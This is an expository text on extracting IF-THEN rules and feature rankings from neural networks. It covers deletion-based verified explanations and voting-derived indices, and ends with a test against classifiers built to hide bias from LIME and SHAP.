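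The result therefore depends on how the program generates its queries. TREPAN draws values from each input's distribution in the training data, so if every training record included a, it would never generate a patient without a. REFNE picks values at random from each input's whole range, so about half of its artificial patients would lack a, and a tree fitted to them would test a first.

ANN-DT, another tree-building method described in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, generates cases close to the training data. It can choose its tests by how closely variation in an input matches variation in the network's output. This comes closer to measuring the input's significance, but by this measure an input that never varies in the sample still has no significance.

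Information gain also favours inputs with many different values. A patient's record number would separate the decisions perfectly, since each group would contain one person. C4.5 corrects for this by dividing the gain by a measure of how finely the test splits the cases, so the choice of criterion can change which factor comes first.

Even with a balanced sample, the first test shows which factor best sorts the network's decisions, not which factor matters most causally, because the network may have learned associations that are not causal. Duch and colleagues remark that predictive methods such as neural networks were never explicitly designed to find causal relationships. A tree fitted to a network's answers has no other source of information about causes.

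### Ranking the inputs before learning the rules

According to *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, DEDEC, which Tickle, Orlowski and Diederich proposed in 1994, first ranks the inputs by importance using the network's weights. It then selects clusters of similar cases and learns rules from them with an ordinary rule-learning program, using only the important inputs.

The ranking for the referral unit is a, b, c, d. Suppose DEDEC keeps the first two and its rule-learning program receives all sixteen combinations.

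| Findings the program can see | Combinations referred |
|---|---|
| a and b | 4 of 4 |
| a without b | 3 of 4 |
| b without a | 1 of 4 |
| Neither | 0 of 4 |

The best decision is to refer whenever a is present, whatever the value of b. The program would therefore learn IF a THEN refer, which agrees with the unit on fourteen combinations. Factor b came second in the ranking but does not appear in the rule. The ranking excluded c and d, although they affect the unit's decisions in exactly the same way as b.

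DEDEC measures the size of the weights, which in a single unit is each finding's effect on the score. The ranking determines which inputs the rule-learning program may use, but the rules do not include the ranking, so a doctor would also need the ranked list. El Mekkaoui and colleagues say that DEDEC analyses the weights to find causal factors in the trained network. These can only be factors that influence the network's output, because the weights contain no separate information about what causes an illness.

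BRAINNE, also from 1994, instead adds the network's outputs to its inputs, retrains the network, and ranks the inputs whose weights change least as the most important. Stability during retraining may be a useful sign of importance, but it is not the same as a large effect on the score or the decision.

### Ranking factors from the finished rules

In *CLIP4*, Cios and Kurgan (2004) work in the opposite direction, with a program of the same name that learns rules from data and then uses them to rank the factors. The program does not need a network, but someone could run it on a network's decisions instead of the true answers.

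CLIP4 gives each rule a goodness value, which is the percentage of positive training cases (those in the class the rules describe) that the rule covers. Each combination of an attribute and a value, such as "fever present", receives the total goodness of the rules that contain it. The program rescales these totals so that the highest is 100. An attribute's goodness is the average goodness of all its possible values.

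Cios and Kurgan demonstrate this on MONKS1, an artificial problem with six attributes. A case is positive if attributes 1 and 2 have the same value or if attribute 5 has the value 1. CLIP4 found four rules, which simplify to these two conditions.

| Condition of the rule | Positive cases covered | Goodness | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute 5 is 1 | 29 of 62 | 46 | 100 |
| Attributes 1 and 2 are both 3 | 17 of 62 | 27 | 58.7 |
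| Attributes 1 and 2 are both 2 | 15 of 62 | 24 | 52.2 |
| Attributes 1 and 2 are both 1 | 9 of 62 | 14 | 30.4 |

Attribute 1 has three possible values, so its goodness is (58.7 + 52.2 + 30.4) / 3 = 47.1. Attribute 2 has the same goodness. Attribute 5 has four possible values, three of which appear in no rule, so its goodness is 100 / 4 = 25. Attribute 5 therefore ranks third among the attributes, even though "attribute 5 is 1" ranks first among the individual values.

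Cios and Kurgan say that the rankings fully agree with the definition of the problem. The rankings do separate the three relevant attributes from the three irrelevant ones, but the order among the relevant ones is less convincing. When attribute 5 equals 1 and attributes 1 and 2 differ, a case is positive only because of attribute 5, yet the attribute ranking puts it third. If the data had recorded attribute 5 only as "1" or "not 1", its goodness would have been 50 and it would have ranked first, even though the rules would have meant the same thing.

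The ranking also depends on how common each kind of case is. Among the clinic's 100 patients, the rules "a and b" and "a and c" each cover 45 of the 50 referrals, so each rule has a goodness of 90. By CLIP4's formula, the final values for a, b, c and d are 50, 25, 25 and 0. Cios and Kurgan recommend discarding attributes with a goodness of 0 as irrelevant. Discarding d would be reasonable for describing these records, but the unit would still refer a new patient with only a and d, and would not refer one with only a.

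*xDNN(ASP)* uses a simpler count, measuring a feature's importance as its share of all feature occurrences in the extracted rules. On artificial data in which only the first two of ten features affected the answer, those two ranked highest. The paper says SHAP identified the same top features but gives no figures for the comparison. Since the two features matter equally by construction, the experiment tests whether the count can find relevant factors, but not whether it can rank them correctly.

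The number of times a factor occurs depends on how the rules are written. Here are three sets of referral rules for the unit, each with a fidelity of 100 per cent if patients who match no rule are not referred.

| Set of rules | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSET's four rules | 33% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Four rules from a tree that tests a, b, c and d in order | 31% | 31% | 23% | 15% |
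| Eight rules that each specify all four findings | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In the rules from the tree, b ties with a only because the tree tests b on every path that leads to referral. In the eight long rules, the surplus conditions remove the ranking altogether. Such counts can still help engineers. On a harder artificial task, *xDNN(ASP)* multiplies how often a hidden unit appears as a conclusion by how often it appears as a condition, and finds that a few units dominate. A network with 10 hidden units was then about as accurate (92.1 per cent) as one with 128 (91.9 per cent).

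Programs can also rank the rules instead of the factors. In *xDNN(ASP)*, a rule's coverage is the number of training cases that meet its conditions, and its confidence is the share of those cases that it classifies correctly. CLIP4 accepts the rules with the highest coverage first and breaks ties by choosing the shortest.

Coverage measures how common a pattern is. Among the clinic's patients, the rule "a and b" would rank well above "a and d", which covers nobody. For a new patient with a and d, however, "a and d" is the only one of SUBSET's four rules that applies. CLIP4 also uses coverage to settle conflicts between rules. If rules with goodness values of 10 and 20 support one class and rules with values of 50 and 5 support another, it chooses the second class because its total is 55 rather than 30. A common pattern therefore gets more weight, whether or not it is stronger evidence about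 the patient.

Confidence measures how reliable a rule is, but like coverage, it does not rank the conditions inside the rule. If "correct" means agreeing with the unit, the rule "IF a THEN refer" has a confidence of 50 / 70, or 71 per cent, for the clinic's patients, while "a and b" has 100 per cent. Every valid rule that covers at least one patient has a confidence of 100 per cent in this sense, so confidence cannot rank valid rules. If "correct" means matching the true diagnosis, a low confidence may mean that the network is wrong rather than that the rule describes it badly.

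### When there is no further order to report

For a yes-or-no decision, the factors may have no order to leave out. In case B, the decision needs a and b equally, and the rule "a and b" describes it completely. Factor a contributed more to the score, which is useful to know if the hospital also uses the score to decide whom the specialist should see first. If the hospital uses only the decision, ranking a above b could suggest a difference that doesn't affect the patient.

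The same defence applies to b, c and d throughout the unit, because swapping their weights changes no decision. A method that ranks b above d describes the score correctly, but the rules don't need that ranking to describe correctly who gets referred.

In case A, a is sufficient with any one of the other three findings, while b without a needs both c and d. This difference affects the decisions, but the rule "a and b" looks the same in case A as in case B. A doctor can see the difference only by comparing all the rules that cover the patient.

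## Maximally general rules and how they are computed

A doctor comparing the rules that cover a patient needs a list of every alternative, without redundant rules. In case A, eight sets of findings guarantee referral, but four of them only add findings to a shorter set that already guarantees it. The other four are the maximally general rules.

### Two requirements

*Neural Networks and Database Systems* (Schikuta, 2008) draws on Gallant's 1993 book about connectionist expert systems, which use a neural network as their knowledge base, and sets two requirements for an IF-THEN rule. The rule must be valid, meaning that it holds for every possible combination of values, including the values of variables it does not mention. It must also be maximally general, meaning that deleting any condition makes it invalid. For a single unit, MACIE's ordering by weight already produces rules that meet both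 requirements.

To state this formally, let v₁, …, vₙ be the values in the case and κ(v) the network's decision. Let *S* be a set of the case's factors and Ω the set of allowed inputs. The rule whose conditions are the factors in *S* is valid if

for every input x in Ω: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in *S*, then κ(x) = κ(v).

The rule is maximally general if it is valid and removing any one factor from *S* makes it invalid. Testing the factors one at a time is enough, because a rule with fewer conditions covers more inputs. If dropping one condition makes the rule cover an input with a different decision, the rule will still cover that input after more conditions are dropped.

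Logicians call such a set of conditions a prime implicant. In *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023), Biradar, Izza and colleagues trace its use for explaining classifiers to a 2018 paper by Shih and colleagues, and the more general "abductive explanation" to a 2019 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls the same idea a "minimal sufficient explanation". A prime implicant can describe a whole model, whereas an abductive explanation uses only the values found in one case.

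### The four rules for case A

The patient in case A has all four findings, which have weights 5, 3, 2 and 1. The threshold is 6. A rule for this patient either includes finding a or leaves it out.

- If it includes a, it guarantees 5 points and needs only one more. Any of b, c and d supplies that, which gives three rules: a and b; a and c; a and d.
- If it leaves a out, the other three findings are worth 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points, exactly the threshold. The rule therefore needs all of them: b, c and d.

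These are also the four rules SUBSET extracted for the whole unit, because a patient with every finding meets the conditions of every referral rule. In case B, only "a and b" applies.

Swapping any two of b, c and d throughout the list leaves the list unchanged, so the three findings are interchangeable in the decision even though their weights are 3, 2 and 1.

Decisions not to refer also have maximally general rules. A patient with only finding a scores 5, and the only maximally general rule for this decision is IF b, c and d are absent THEN do not refer. Finding a has the largest weight, but it does not appear in the rule because its presence counted against the decision.

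### Removing one condition at a time

For a larger model, the deletion algorithm can find one maximally general rule. It needs a verifier, a program that can prove a rule valid or find a counterexample, which is an allowed input that meets the rule's conditions but gets a different decision. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) traces this type of algorithm to a 1991 paper by Chinneck and Dravnieks.

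1. Start with a rule that contains every factor of the case. This rule is valid because no other input meets all its conditions.
2. Remove one condition and ask the verifier whether the shorter rule is still valid.
3. If the verifier proves it, leave the condition out for good. If it finds a counterexample, put the condition back.
4. Continue until every condition has had one turn.

Here is the result for case A when the program tries the findings in alphabetical order.

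| Condition tried | Conditions that would remain | Lowest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c and d | 6 | leave a out |
| b | c and d | 3 | keep b |
| c | b and d | 4 | keep c |
| d | b and c | 5 | keep d |

One pass through the conditions is enough. If the rule needed condition b when the program tested b, it still needs b later, because the program has only removed conditions since then. A case with *n* factors therefore takes *n* checks.

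The deletion algorithm differs from RULENEG in leaving a removed condition out while it tests the rest, and from Levey's program in continuing after the first condition it cannot remove. In the network with a cough, a wheeze and fatigue, Levey's search returned "wheeze and fatigue". The deletion algorithm goes on to try removing fatigue, finds that the wheeze alone reaches the threshold, and returns "wheeze".

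Testing every factor separately and dropping all those that pass would be quicker but unsound. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that two factors may each be dispensable while the decision needs at least one of them. The cough and the wheeze are such a pair. A program can, however, safely search in parallel for factors that must stay. If removing one factor from the full rule produces a counterexample, that factor belongs to every maximally general rule for the case. This search finds both a and b in case B, but nothing in case A, because the decision there is overdetermined.

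### Checking a rule in a network with hidden layers

For the referral unit, a check means adding up the weights of the remaining findings. Hidden layers make the check much harder, because an omitted input can raise the activations of some hidden units and lower those of others.

Take a small network that recommends discharging a patient when its score is above 0. Normal oxygen adds 1.5 points. The temperature, x, runs from −1 (low) through 0 (normal) to 1 (high). Two hidden units respond to it, and both are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on their total if it is positive and otherwise output 0. With normal oxygen, the score is

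1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

The question is whether the program can drop the temperature and keep the rule IF oxygen is normal THEN discharge. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, use a verifier that works by branch and bound, which would proceed like this:

1. **Search.** Try some temperatures and look for a score of 0 or less. There is none, but a few trials prove nothing about the rest.
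2. **Bound.** Each hidden unit outputs between 0 and 1, so the score cannot fall below 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too low to settle the question.
3. **Branch.** Split the problem according to whether x is at least 0. If it is, the low-temperature unit outputs 0 and the score is at least 0.5. If it is not, the high-temperature unit outputs 0 and the score is again at least 0.5.

Both branches give a positive score, so the rule is valid. The bound in step 2 was too pessimistic because it included the penalties for a high and a low temperature at once. Real verifiers usually calculate tighter bounds by tracking the inputs that units share, which would settle this example without a split. In larger networks, even those bounds leave many units undecided, so the verifier has to split again inside each branch.

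With *k* undecided units there can be 2ᵏ combinations of "on" and "off", about a million for 20 units. A good bound often rules out a whole branch at once, so most checks need to try far fewer combinations. But the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network, and the time can grow exponentially in the worst case. Biradar and colleagues note that fast algorithms exist for some simpler models, such as naive Bayes classifiers and monotonic classifiers, in which raising an input can only push the decision in one direction. For a monotonic model, a program can set every omitted input to its least favourable value and run the model once.

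A check may take too long, so verifiers normally have a time limit, and a third possible result is "no answer". De Palma and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained on breast-cancer data. The case has nine measurements, and the verifier lets each omitted measurement vary by up to 0.6.

| Measurement | Verifier's answer | In the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | proved | no |
| 6 | counterexample | yes |
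| 7 | no answer | yes |
| 8 | proved | no |
| 9 | no answer | yes |

The resulting rule contains measurements 6, 7 and 9. It is certainly valid, but only measurement 6 is known to be necessary. The other two may be there only because the verifier ran out of time, so a doctor who treats all three alike could be relying on measurements the rule doesn't need.

### The order of removal

The deletion algorithm returns one rule, which depends on the order in which it tries to delete the conditions. In case A, if the program tries to delete a first, it returns "b, c and d". Otherwise it keeps a and whichever of b, c and d it tries last. Six of the 24 possible orders lead to each of the four rules, so a program that picks its order at random is equally likely to return any of them.

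None of this guarantees a short rule. Boumazouza and colleagues distinguish a minimal explanation, from which no condition can be removed, from a minimum one, which has the fewest conditions. All four rules for case A are minimal, but "b, c and d" is not minimum.

In larger networks, the order in which inputs are tried greatly affects the rule's length. De Palma and colleagues compared several orders on a network with 100 hidden units that recognises traffic signs. An order taken from an earlier system, VeriX, left an average of 852 pixels in the rule, while their own left 287. To get their order, they let one pixel vary at a time and calculate a lower bound on the network's margin over the nearest competing class. They then try the pixels that leave the largest margin first. Levey's program ranked a loan applicant's inputs in much the same way.

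Boumazouza and colleagues object that this is circular, since choosing a good order requires knowing which features are important, which the explanation is supposed to reveal. The circularity does not affect the proof, because the verifier checks every removal regardless of order. But the program leaves its initial ranking out of the rule it prints, as DEDEC did, so a user who wants the ranking has to ask for it separately.

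### How many rules there can be

A program could rerun the algorithm with different orders and collect the rules, but there may be too many to collect. Suppose a unit refers anyone who has at least half of *n* findings. For a patient with all *n*, every set of *n*/2 findings is a maximally general rule.

| Findings | Maximally general rules |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 252 |
| 20 | 184,756 |
| 30 | 155,117,520 |

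The number of maximally general rules grows exponentially, and a better verifier cannot change that. Here a single M-of-N rule could replace the whole list because the findings are interchangeable. A network with unequal weights and hidden units may have no such summary.

### Sizes and times reached so far

Most recent tests use images, and an omitted pixel may change by at most a small amount ε on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The set Ω contains only images that close to the original, so the rules are proven only for small changes. Changing an omitted pixel from black to white could still reverse the decision.

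De Palma and colleagues explained decisions about 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. These are average results for their program, FaVeX. The hidden-unit counts for the two largest networks are for slightly bigger images.

| Hidden units | ε | Pixels in the rule | Pixels with no answer | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | not reported | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | not reported | 48 seconds |
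| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 94 | 10 minutes |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 249 | 74 minutes |

FaVeX is fast partly because it tests pixels in batches. It first tries to free all of them, then each half, then each quarter. If the verifier proves that a whole batch can vary together, FaVeX doesn't have to check those pixels separately. Once a single pixel fails, FaVeX switches to testing the rest one by one, because further large batches are unlikely to pass. On the network with 20 hidden units, testing every pixel separately took 183 seconds on average, compared with 21 for FaVeX.

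The last row of the table covers only three images, and the network came from earlier work on training networks to be easier to verify. With the standard deletion algorithm, each image took about four hours, and the verifier found no counterexamples. The rules averaged 452 pixels, none of which was shown to be necessary.

De Palma and colleagues changed the algorithm for the two largest networks. When the verifier returns no answer about a pixel, they still list it in the rule but let it vary in all later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. They regard the pixels that produce counterexamples as more important to the explanation than the unanswered ones, so the rule also gives a crude ranking of its pixels.

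That order needs care, because a counterexample found this way may depend on the unanswered pixels varying too. In the breast-cancer case, for example, the modified search returns measurements 6, 7, 8 and 9 and puts 8 in the more important group, but 8 is unnecessary because the standard search had already proved that 6, 7 and 9 are enough.

FAME, a program by Boumazouza and colleagues, works out which features it can free together, so it doesn't need a fixed order. It calculates linear bounds for the whole network and uses them to set an upper limit on how much varying each feature could reduce the lead over a rival class. A group of features is safe to free if these maximum reductions add up to no more than the lead. With only two classes, this is the same comparison of swings with slack that works for a single threshold unit.

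With more than two classes, the group has to be safe against every rival class at once. In an example from *FAME*, the predicted class scores 10 points above one rival and 20 above another.

| Feature | Cost against rival 1 (lead 10) | Cost against rival 2 (lead 20) | Largest share of a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME first frees feature 3, which has the smallest share. Freeing feature 1 as well brings the totals to 5 and 11, still within both leads. Freeing feature 2 would raise the first total to 12, so feature 2 stays in the rule. FAME then recalculates the bounds, which become tighter as fewer features remain undecided, and tries again.

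Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME, followed by an exact final check, with VeriX+, the successor to VeriX. They tested both on digits with ε = 0.05 and traffic signs with ε = 0.01.

| Network | VeriX+: features in rule | VeriX+: time | FAME: features in rule | FAME: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 s | 224 | 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 s | 114 | 34 s |
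| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 s | 333 | 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 138 s |

The FAME paper says that its method consistently gives smaller explanations. On the fully connected network for traffic signs, however, FAME gave a longer one, although it ran faster.

Another test used a deeper network, ResNet-2B, on colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. The exact method ran out of time or memory. FAME's repeated rounds took about 32 minutes per image and freed 476 pixels on average, which leaves a rule with 548 conditions. The complete program adds a step that can only free more pixels, yet its average is lower, at 241 freed pixels, or 783 conditions. The two averages may cover different sets of images. On either average, the rule sets conditions on more than half of the pixels. The rules are valid but not known to be maximally general.

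A rule with hundreds of pixels is no use as a list of conditions, although a doctor might learn something from seeing the pixels marked on a scan. The method is better suited to records with a dozen or so named measurements, because the verifier has few conditions to test and a person can read the result.

### Rules that hold with high probability

Allowing exceptions can make a rule shorter but less precise. Biradar and colleagues mention probabilistic abductive explanations, which other researchers developed from 2021 onwards. These require the decision to stay the same with at least a chosen probability across the allowed inputs that meet the conditions, rather than for every such input.

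If all sixteen combinations of findings are equally common, the referral unit refers 87.5 per cent of patients with a, 75 per cent of those with any two of b, c and d, and 62.5 per cent of those with any one of them. Case A then has these rules with no removable condition.

| Required probability | Rules |
|---|---|
| 100% | a and b; a and c; a and d; b, c and d |
| 85% | a; b, c and d |
| 75% | a; b and c; b and d; c and d |

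At 85 per cent, "a" is a sufficient rule by itself, and this short rule shows a's greater influence. However, the probability depends on who the patients are. Among the clinic's 100 patients, the unit refers only 71 per cent of those with a, so "a" fails the same requirement there. The rule also has exceptions among real patients, because the unit does not refer someone who has a and nothing else.

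The argument that one pass of deletions is enough also no longer holds when exceptions are allowed. An example is a patient with a and d but neither b nor c, when the requirement is 85 per cent.

1. The program tries to remove d. The unit refers only half of the patients who have a but lack b and c, so d stays.
2. It removes the absence of b and then the absence of c, because a and d guarantee referral without them.
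3. It tries to remove a. The unit refers 62.5 per cent of patients with d, so a stays.

The program stops with "a and d", even though d can now be removed, because the unit refers 87.5 per cent of all patients with a. Removing conditions can only make it harder for an exact rule to hold, but it can lower a probability and then raise it again. The program would have to test d again, and even that can miss a shorter rule that requires removing two conditions together.

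### When inputs depend on one another

A rule is valid only if it holds for every allowed input, so its validity depends on which inputs the analyst allows. So far, the referral unit could receive any of the sixteen combinations. Now suppose that b never occurs without c, perhaps because b is a severe form of the same symptom.

Condition c is then redundant in the rule "b, c and d", because any patient with b and d must also have c and therefore scores at least 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The rule shortens to "b and d", which cannot be shortened further, since b alone guarantees only 5 points (3 for b and 2 for c) and d alone guarantees only 1. The other three rules do not change.

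| Allowed inputs | Maximally general rules for case A |
|---|---|
| All sixteen combinations | a and b; a and c; a and d; b, c and d |
| b never occurs without c | a and b; a and c; a and d; b and d |
| Every patient has a | b; c; d |

The shorter rule leaves out c even though the network's decision still depends on its 2 points. A doctor who knows that b implies c loses no information, but one who doesn't may think that b and d are enough on their own. If a patient's record shows b and d but not c, perhaps because a nurse forgot to enter c, the score is 4 and the rule is wrong.

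Because of the dependence, the three weaker findings are also no longer interchangeable. Finding c now occurs in one rule, and b and d each occur in two, although the weights have not changed.

The last row doesn't include *a*, and neither did the decision tree fitted to patients who all had it. Its 5 points are always present, so any other finding is enough for a referral. An analyst who wants to know whether the network uses *a* has to allow inputs without it, even if no such patient has ever come to the clinic.

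Only a dependence without exceptions can help make a rule exactly valid. Among the clinic's patients, b and c usually occur together, but five patients have b without c. If the analyst assumes that such patients could also have d, the rule "b and d" is not valid, however rare such patients are.

### What one rule can establish

Despite these limits, a maximally general rule fixes two faults of ordinary extracted rules. It has no unnecessary conditions, such as the absent findings in the decision tree's rule. Its conditions are also proven to be sufficient for the network's decision, whereas extracted rules with 95 per cent fidelity may still disagree with the network about a given patient.

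The complete set of rules also provides a test of relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a factor relevant if it occurs in at least one maximally general rule for the case, necessary if it occurs in all of them, and irrelevant if it occurs in none. One of their examples has four yes-or-no inputs, and the case is x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1, with the decision 0. It has two rules:

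- IF x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 THEN 0.
- IF x₂ = 0 and x₄ = 1 THEN 0.

So x₂ is necessary, x₁ and x₄ are relevant but replaceable, and x₃ is irrelevant. Any valid rule that contains an irrelevant factor remains valid without it. In the system that Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed, with the score x + y + 10xz + 10yz, the rules are "x" and "y". The test therefore identifies z as irrelevant, although SHAP ranks it first for the score.

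Huang and Marques-Silva also relate these rules to contrastive explanations. Like the explanations that Fernández-Loría and colleagues propose, these are sets of changes that reverse the decision, and no change in a set can be left out. Taken together, the rules for a case contain the same factors as its contrastive explanations. A program can therefore also prove that a factor is relevant by finding one contrastive explanation that contains it. Proving that a factor is irrelevant is harder, because the program has to exclude every rule that might contain it.

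A single rule shows that its own conditions are relevant, but not whether other factors are. Biradar and colleagues describe a model that approves a loan if the applicant either is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. One applicant is 30, wants the loan for education, has a credit score of 750 and has 60,000 in the bank. This approval has three maximally general rules, one using age and purpose, one using credit score and one using bank balance.

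An applicant who sees only the rule "age and purpose" cannot tell that the credit score alone would have been enough, or even that the model considers credit scores. The rule also doesn't rank age against purpose or compare age with the credit score. Showing all three rules would answer most of these questions, but nobody could read every rule in a case that has 184,756 of them.

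## Building a ranking from all the maximally general rules

A set of 184,756 rules is too long for a person to read, but a program can count how often each factor occurs in the rules and rank the factors by the result. Biradar and colleagues propose three such measures, which they call indices. All three use only the maximally general rules for the case, so the size of the score and the number of similar patients do not affect them.

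### Three indices

Two of the indices come from the study of voting. A maximally general rule resembles a coalition of parties that has a majority and would lose it if any party left. The Holler-Packel index counts the rules that contain a factor. The Deegan-Packel index also counts them but gives less weight to rules with more conditions. The responsibility index, adapted from a measure of causal strength by Chockler and Halpern, depends only on the shortest rule that contains the factor.

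Let *R*ᵢ be the set of maximally general rules for the case that contain factor *i*, and let |*S*| be the number of conditions in rule *S*. Then

Holler-Packel index of *i* = the number of rules in *R*ᵢ,

Deegan-Packel index of *i* = Σ 1/|*S*|, summed over the rules *S* in *R*ᵢ,

responsibility of *i* = 1/|*S*|, where *S* is the shortest rule in *R*ᵢ.

A factor that appears in no rule scores 0 on all three. Case A has the rules "a and b", "a and c", "a and d" and "b, c and d".

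| Finding | Holler-Packel | Share of total | Deegan-Packel | Share of total | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3/9 | 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5 | 0.375 | 1/2 |
| b | 2 | 2/9 | 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833 | 0.208 | 1/2 |
| c | 2 | 2/9 | 0.833 | 0.208 | 1/2 |
| d | 2 | 2/9 | 0.833 | 0.208 | 1/2 |

Both counts rank a first and leave the other three tied. Responsibility ties all four findings, because each occurs in some rule with only two conditions.

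### Which question each index answers

Suppose someone draws one of the four rules at random. The chance that it contains a is 3/4, and the chance that it contains d is 1/2. The Holler-Packel index ranks factors by this chance, which is the share of the alternative reasons that use the factor. If they then draw one condition at random from that rule, the chance of getting a is 0.375, which is its Deegan-Packel share. The Deegan-Packel index gives every rule equal credit and splits it equally among the rule's conditions.

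Responsibility instead measures how little support a factor needs from other factors to settle the decision. Finding d needs only finding a, and finding a needs only one of the others, so the two findings score the same.

A medical example separates the indices more clearly. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, analyse a decision tree for meningitis that they adapted from a published one. One patient is a male over five from an urban area. He has petechiae (tiny red spots on the skin), neck stiffness, seizures and a headache, but no vomiting or coma. The tree's answer has four maximally general rules:

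- petechiae;
- over five and neck stiffness;
- over five and no vomiting;
- over five, urban area, seizures and headache.

The three indices follow directly from this list.

| Factor | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over five | 3 | 1.25 | 1/2 |
| Petechiae | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neck stiffness | 1 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| No vomiting | 1 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Urban area, seizures, headache (each) | 1 | 0.25 | 1/4 |
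| No coma, male (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Age ranks first on both counts, but petechiae have the highest responsibility because they are enough on their own to determine the answer. Responsibility is therefore useful to a doctor who wants to know which single finding settled the answer. An auditor who worries that the clinic records ages badly may care more about the counts, since three of the four rules rely on age.

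The Holler-Packel index ranks petechiae and the headache equally, even though the headache is only one of four conditions in its rule. It also produces a tie in the loan example of Biradar and colleagues, where the rules are "age and purpose", "credit score" and "bank balance". Each factor occurs once, but Biradar and colleagues argue that the credit score is more relevant than the age because it is enough by itself. The Deegan-Packel index and responsibility both give the credit score 1 and the age 1/2.

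### What the axioms require

Biradar and colleagues justify each index by listing properties that a ranking should have and proving that no other formula has them all. All three indices share two of these properties. Symmetry means that reordering the factors in the data does not change their scores. The null-feature property means that a factor that appears in no rule scores 0.

Both counts also satisfy a form of monotonicity, which means that a factor that keeps all its rules and gains others must not score lower than before. The last property sets the total that the scores must add up to. Given the other properties, the Holler-Packel index is the only formula whose scores add up to the number of conditions in all the rules together (9 in case A), and the Deegan-Packel index is the only one whose scores add up to the number of rules (4 in case A). Anyone who accepts the other properties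 therefore chooses between the two counts by choosing a total, but a doctor is unlikely to have a reason to prefer either total.

Responsibility needs different properties. A factor must not score lower than another factor whose shortest rule is longer, and it must score 1 if its only rule contains no other factor. If an analyst merges several factors into one, the merged factor's score must not exceed the sum of their separate scores, and it must equal that sum if together they form the shortest rule for each of them. In the loan example, age and purpose each have a responsibility of 1/2, and merged they have a responsibility of 1.

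Many users would prefer scores that add up to 1, like percentages. Biradar and colleagues prove that no index based on these rules can do this and still satisfy symmetry, monotonicity and the null-feature property. For example, if the only rule for one patient is "a", then the finding a must score 1. If another patient has the two rules "a" and "b", then a occurs in the same rules as before and must still score 1. By the same argument, b must also score 1, so the total is 2.

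The shares in the table for case A add up to 1, so they must violate one of the other properties, in this case monotonicity. In case B, the only rule is "a and b", and finding a has a share of 1/2. In case A, a appears in that rule and two others, yet its share falls to 3/9. Shares can therefore rank the factors for one patient, but they can't show that a factor matters more for one patient than for another.

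### Formal feature attribution

*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) derives the same counts in a different way. It defines a factor's formal feature attribution as the proportion of maximally general rules that contain it. In case A this is 3/4 for a and 1/2 for each of the others. A value of 1 means the factor is necessary. The weighted version of the measure gives 0.375 for a and 0.208 for each of the others, the same as the Deegan-Packel shares. Biradar and colleagues, who worked independently, confirm that the two pairs of measures correspond exactly.

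*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) applies the measure to finite automata, simple machines that read a sequence of symbols and accept or reject it, and calls the attribution an "unbiased" measure of influence. If the list of rules is complete, the calculation has no sampling error, but the result still depends on how the data is coded. Suppose a hospital stores b and c in a single field, so that a rule has to include both or neither. Case A then has three rules: "a and the field", "a and d", and "the field and d". Every factor now occurs in two of the three rules, so a no longer ranks first, although the unit makes the same decisions.

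The attributions also depend on which inputs are allowed. If b never occurs without c, for example, the attribution of c in case A falls from 1/2 to 1/4, below that of d, even though d has a smaller weight.

A ranking of this kind is also longer than a rule. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) notes that, in practice, many more factors have a non-zero attribution than appear in a single maximally general rule. In case A, the ranking contains all four findings, while three of the rules need only two each.

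### A test on models built to hide their bias

Biradar and colleagues tested the indices on classifiers designed to make two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, produce misleading explanations. LIME runs the model on artificial inputs near the case and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. Many of these inputs don't look like real records, and in 2020 Slack and colleagues published an attack that exploits this. The classifier bases its decision on a sensitive factor such as race if an input looks real, and on harmless factors otherwise. A method that relies on artificial inputs therefore mostly detects the harmless factors.

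The two datasets were Compas, which covers 6,172 criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, and German Credit, which covers 1,000 loan applicants. The sensitive factor was race in Compas and gender in German Credit. For Compas, the harmless part of the classifier used two synthetic features. The table shows how often each method ranked the sensitive factor first, alone or tied.

| Test | Method under attack | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility |
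|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas, attack on LIME | 0% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 92.1% |
| Compas, attack on SHAP | 41.6% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 94.6% |
| German Credit, attack on LIME | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the attack on SHAP using the German Credit data, SHAP never ranked gender first, while the indices did so for at least roughly 87 per cent of applicants.

Responsibility seems to do best on Compas, but ties explain part of its lead. In the attack on LIME, it also ranked each synthetic feature first for 60.1 per cent of defendants, compared with 15.7 per cent for the two counts. These ties probably occur when the biased and harmless parts of the classifier agree. Race and the two synthetic features are then jointly sufficient whether or not the input looks real, and if no shorter rule contains any of them, all three have a responsibility of 1/3.

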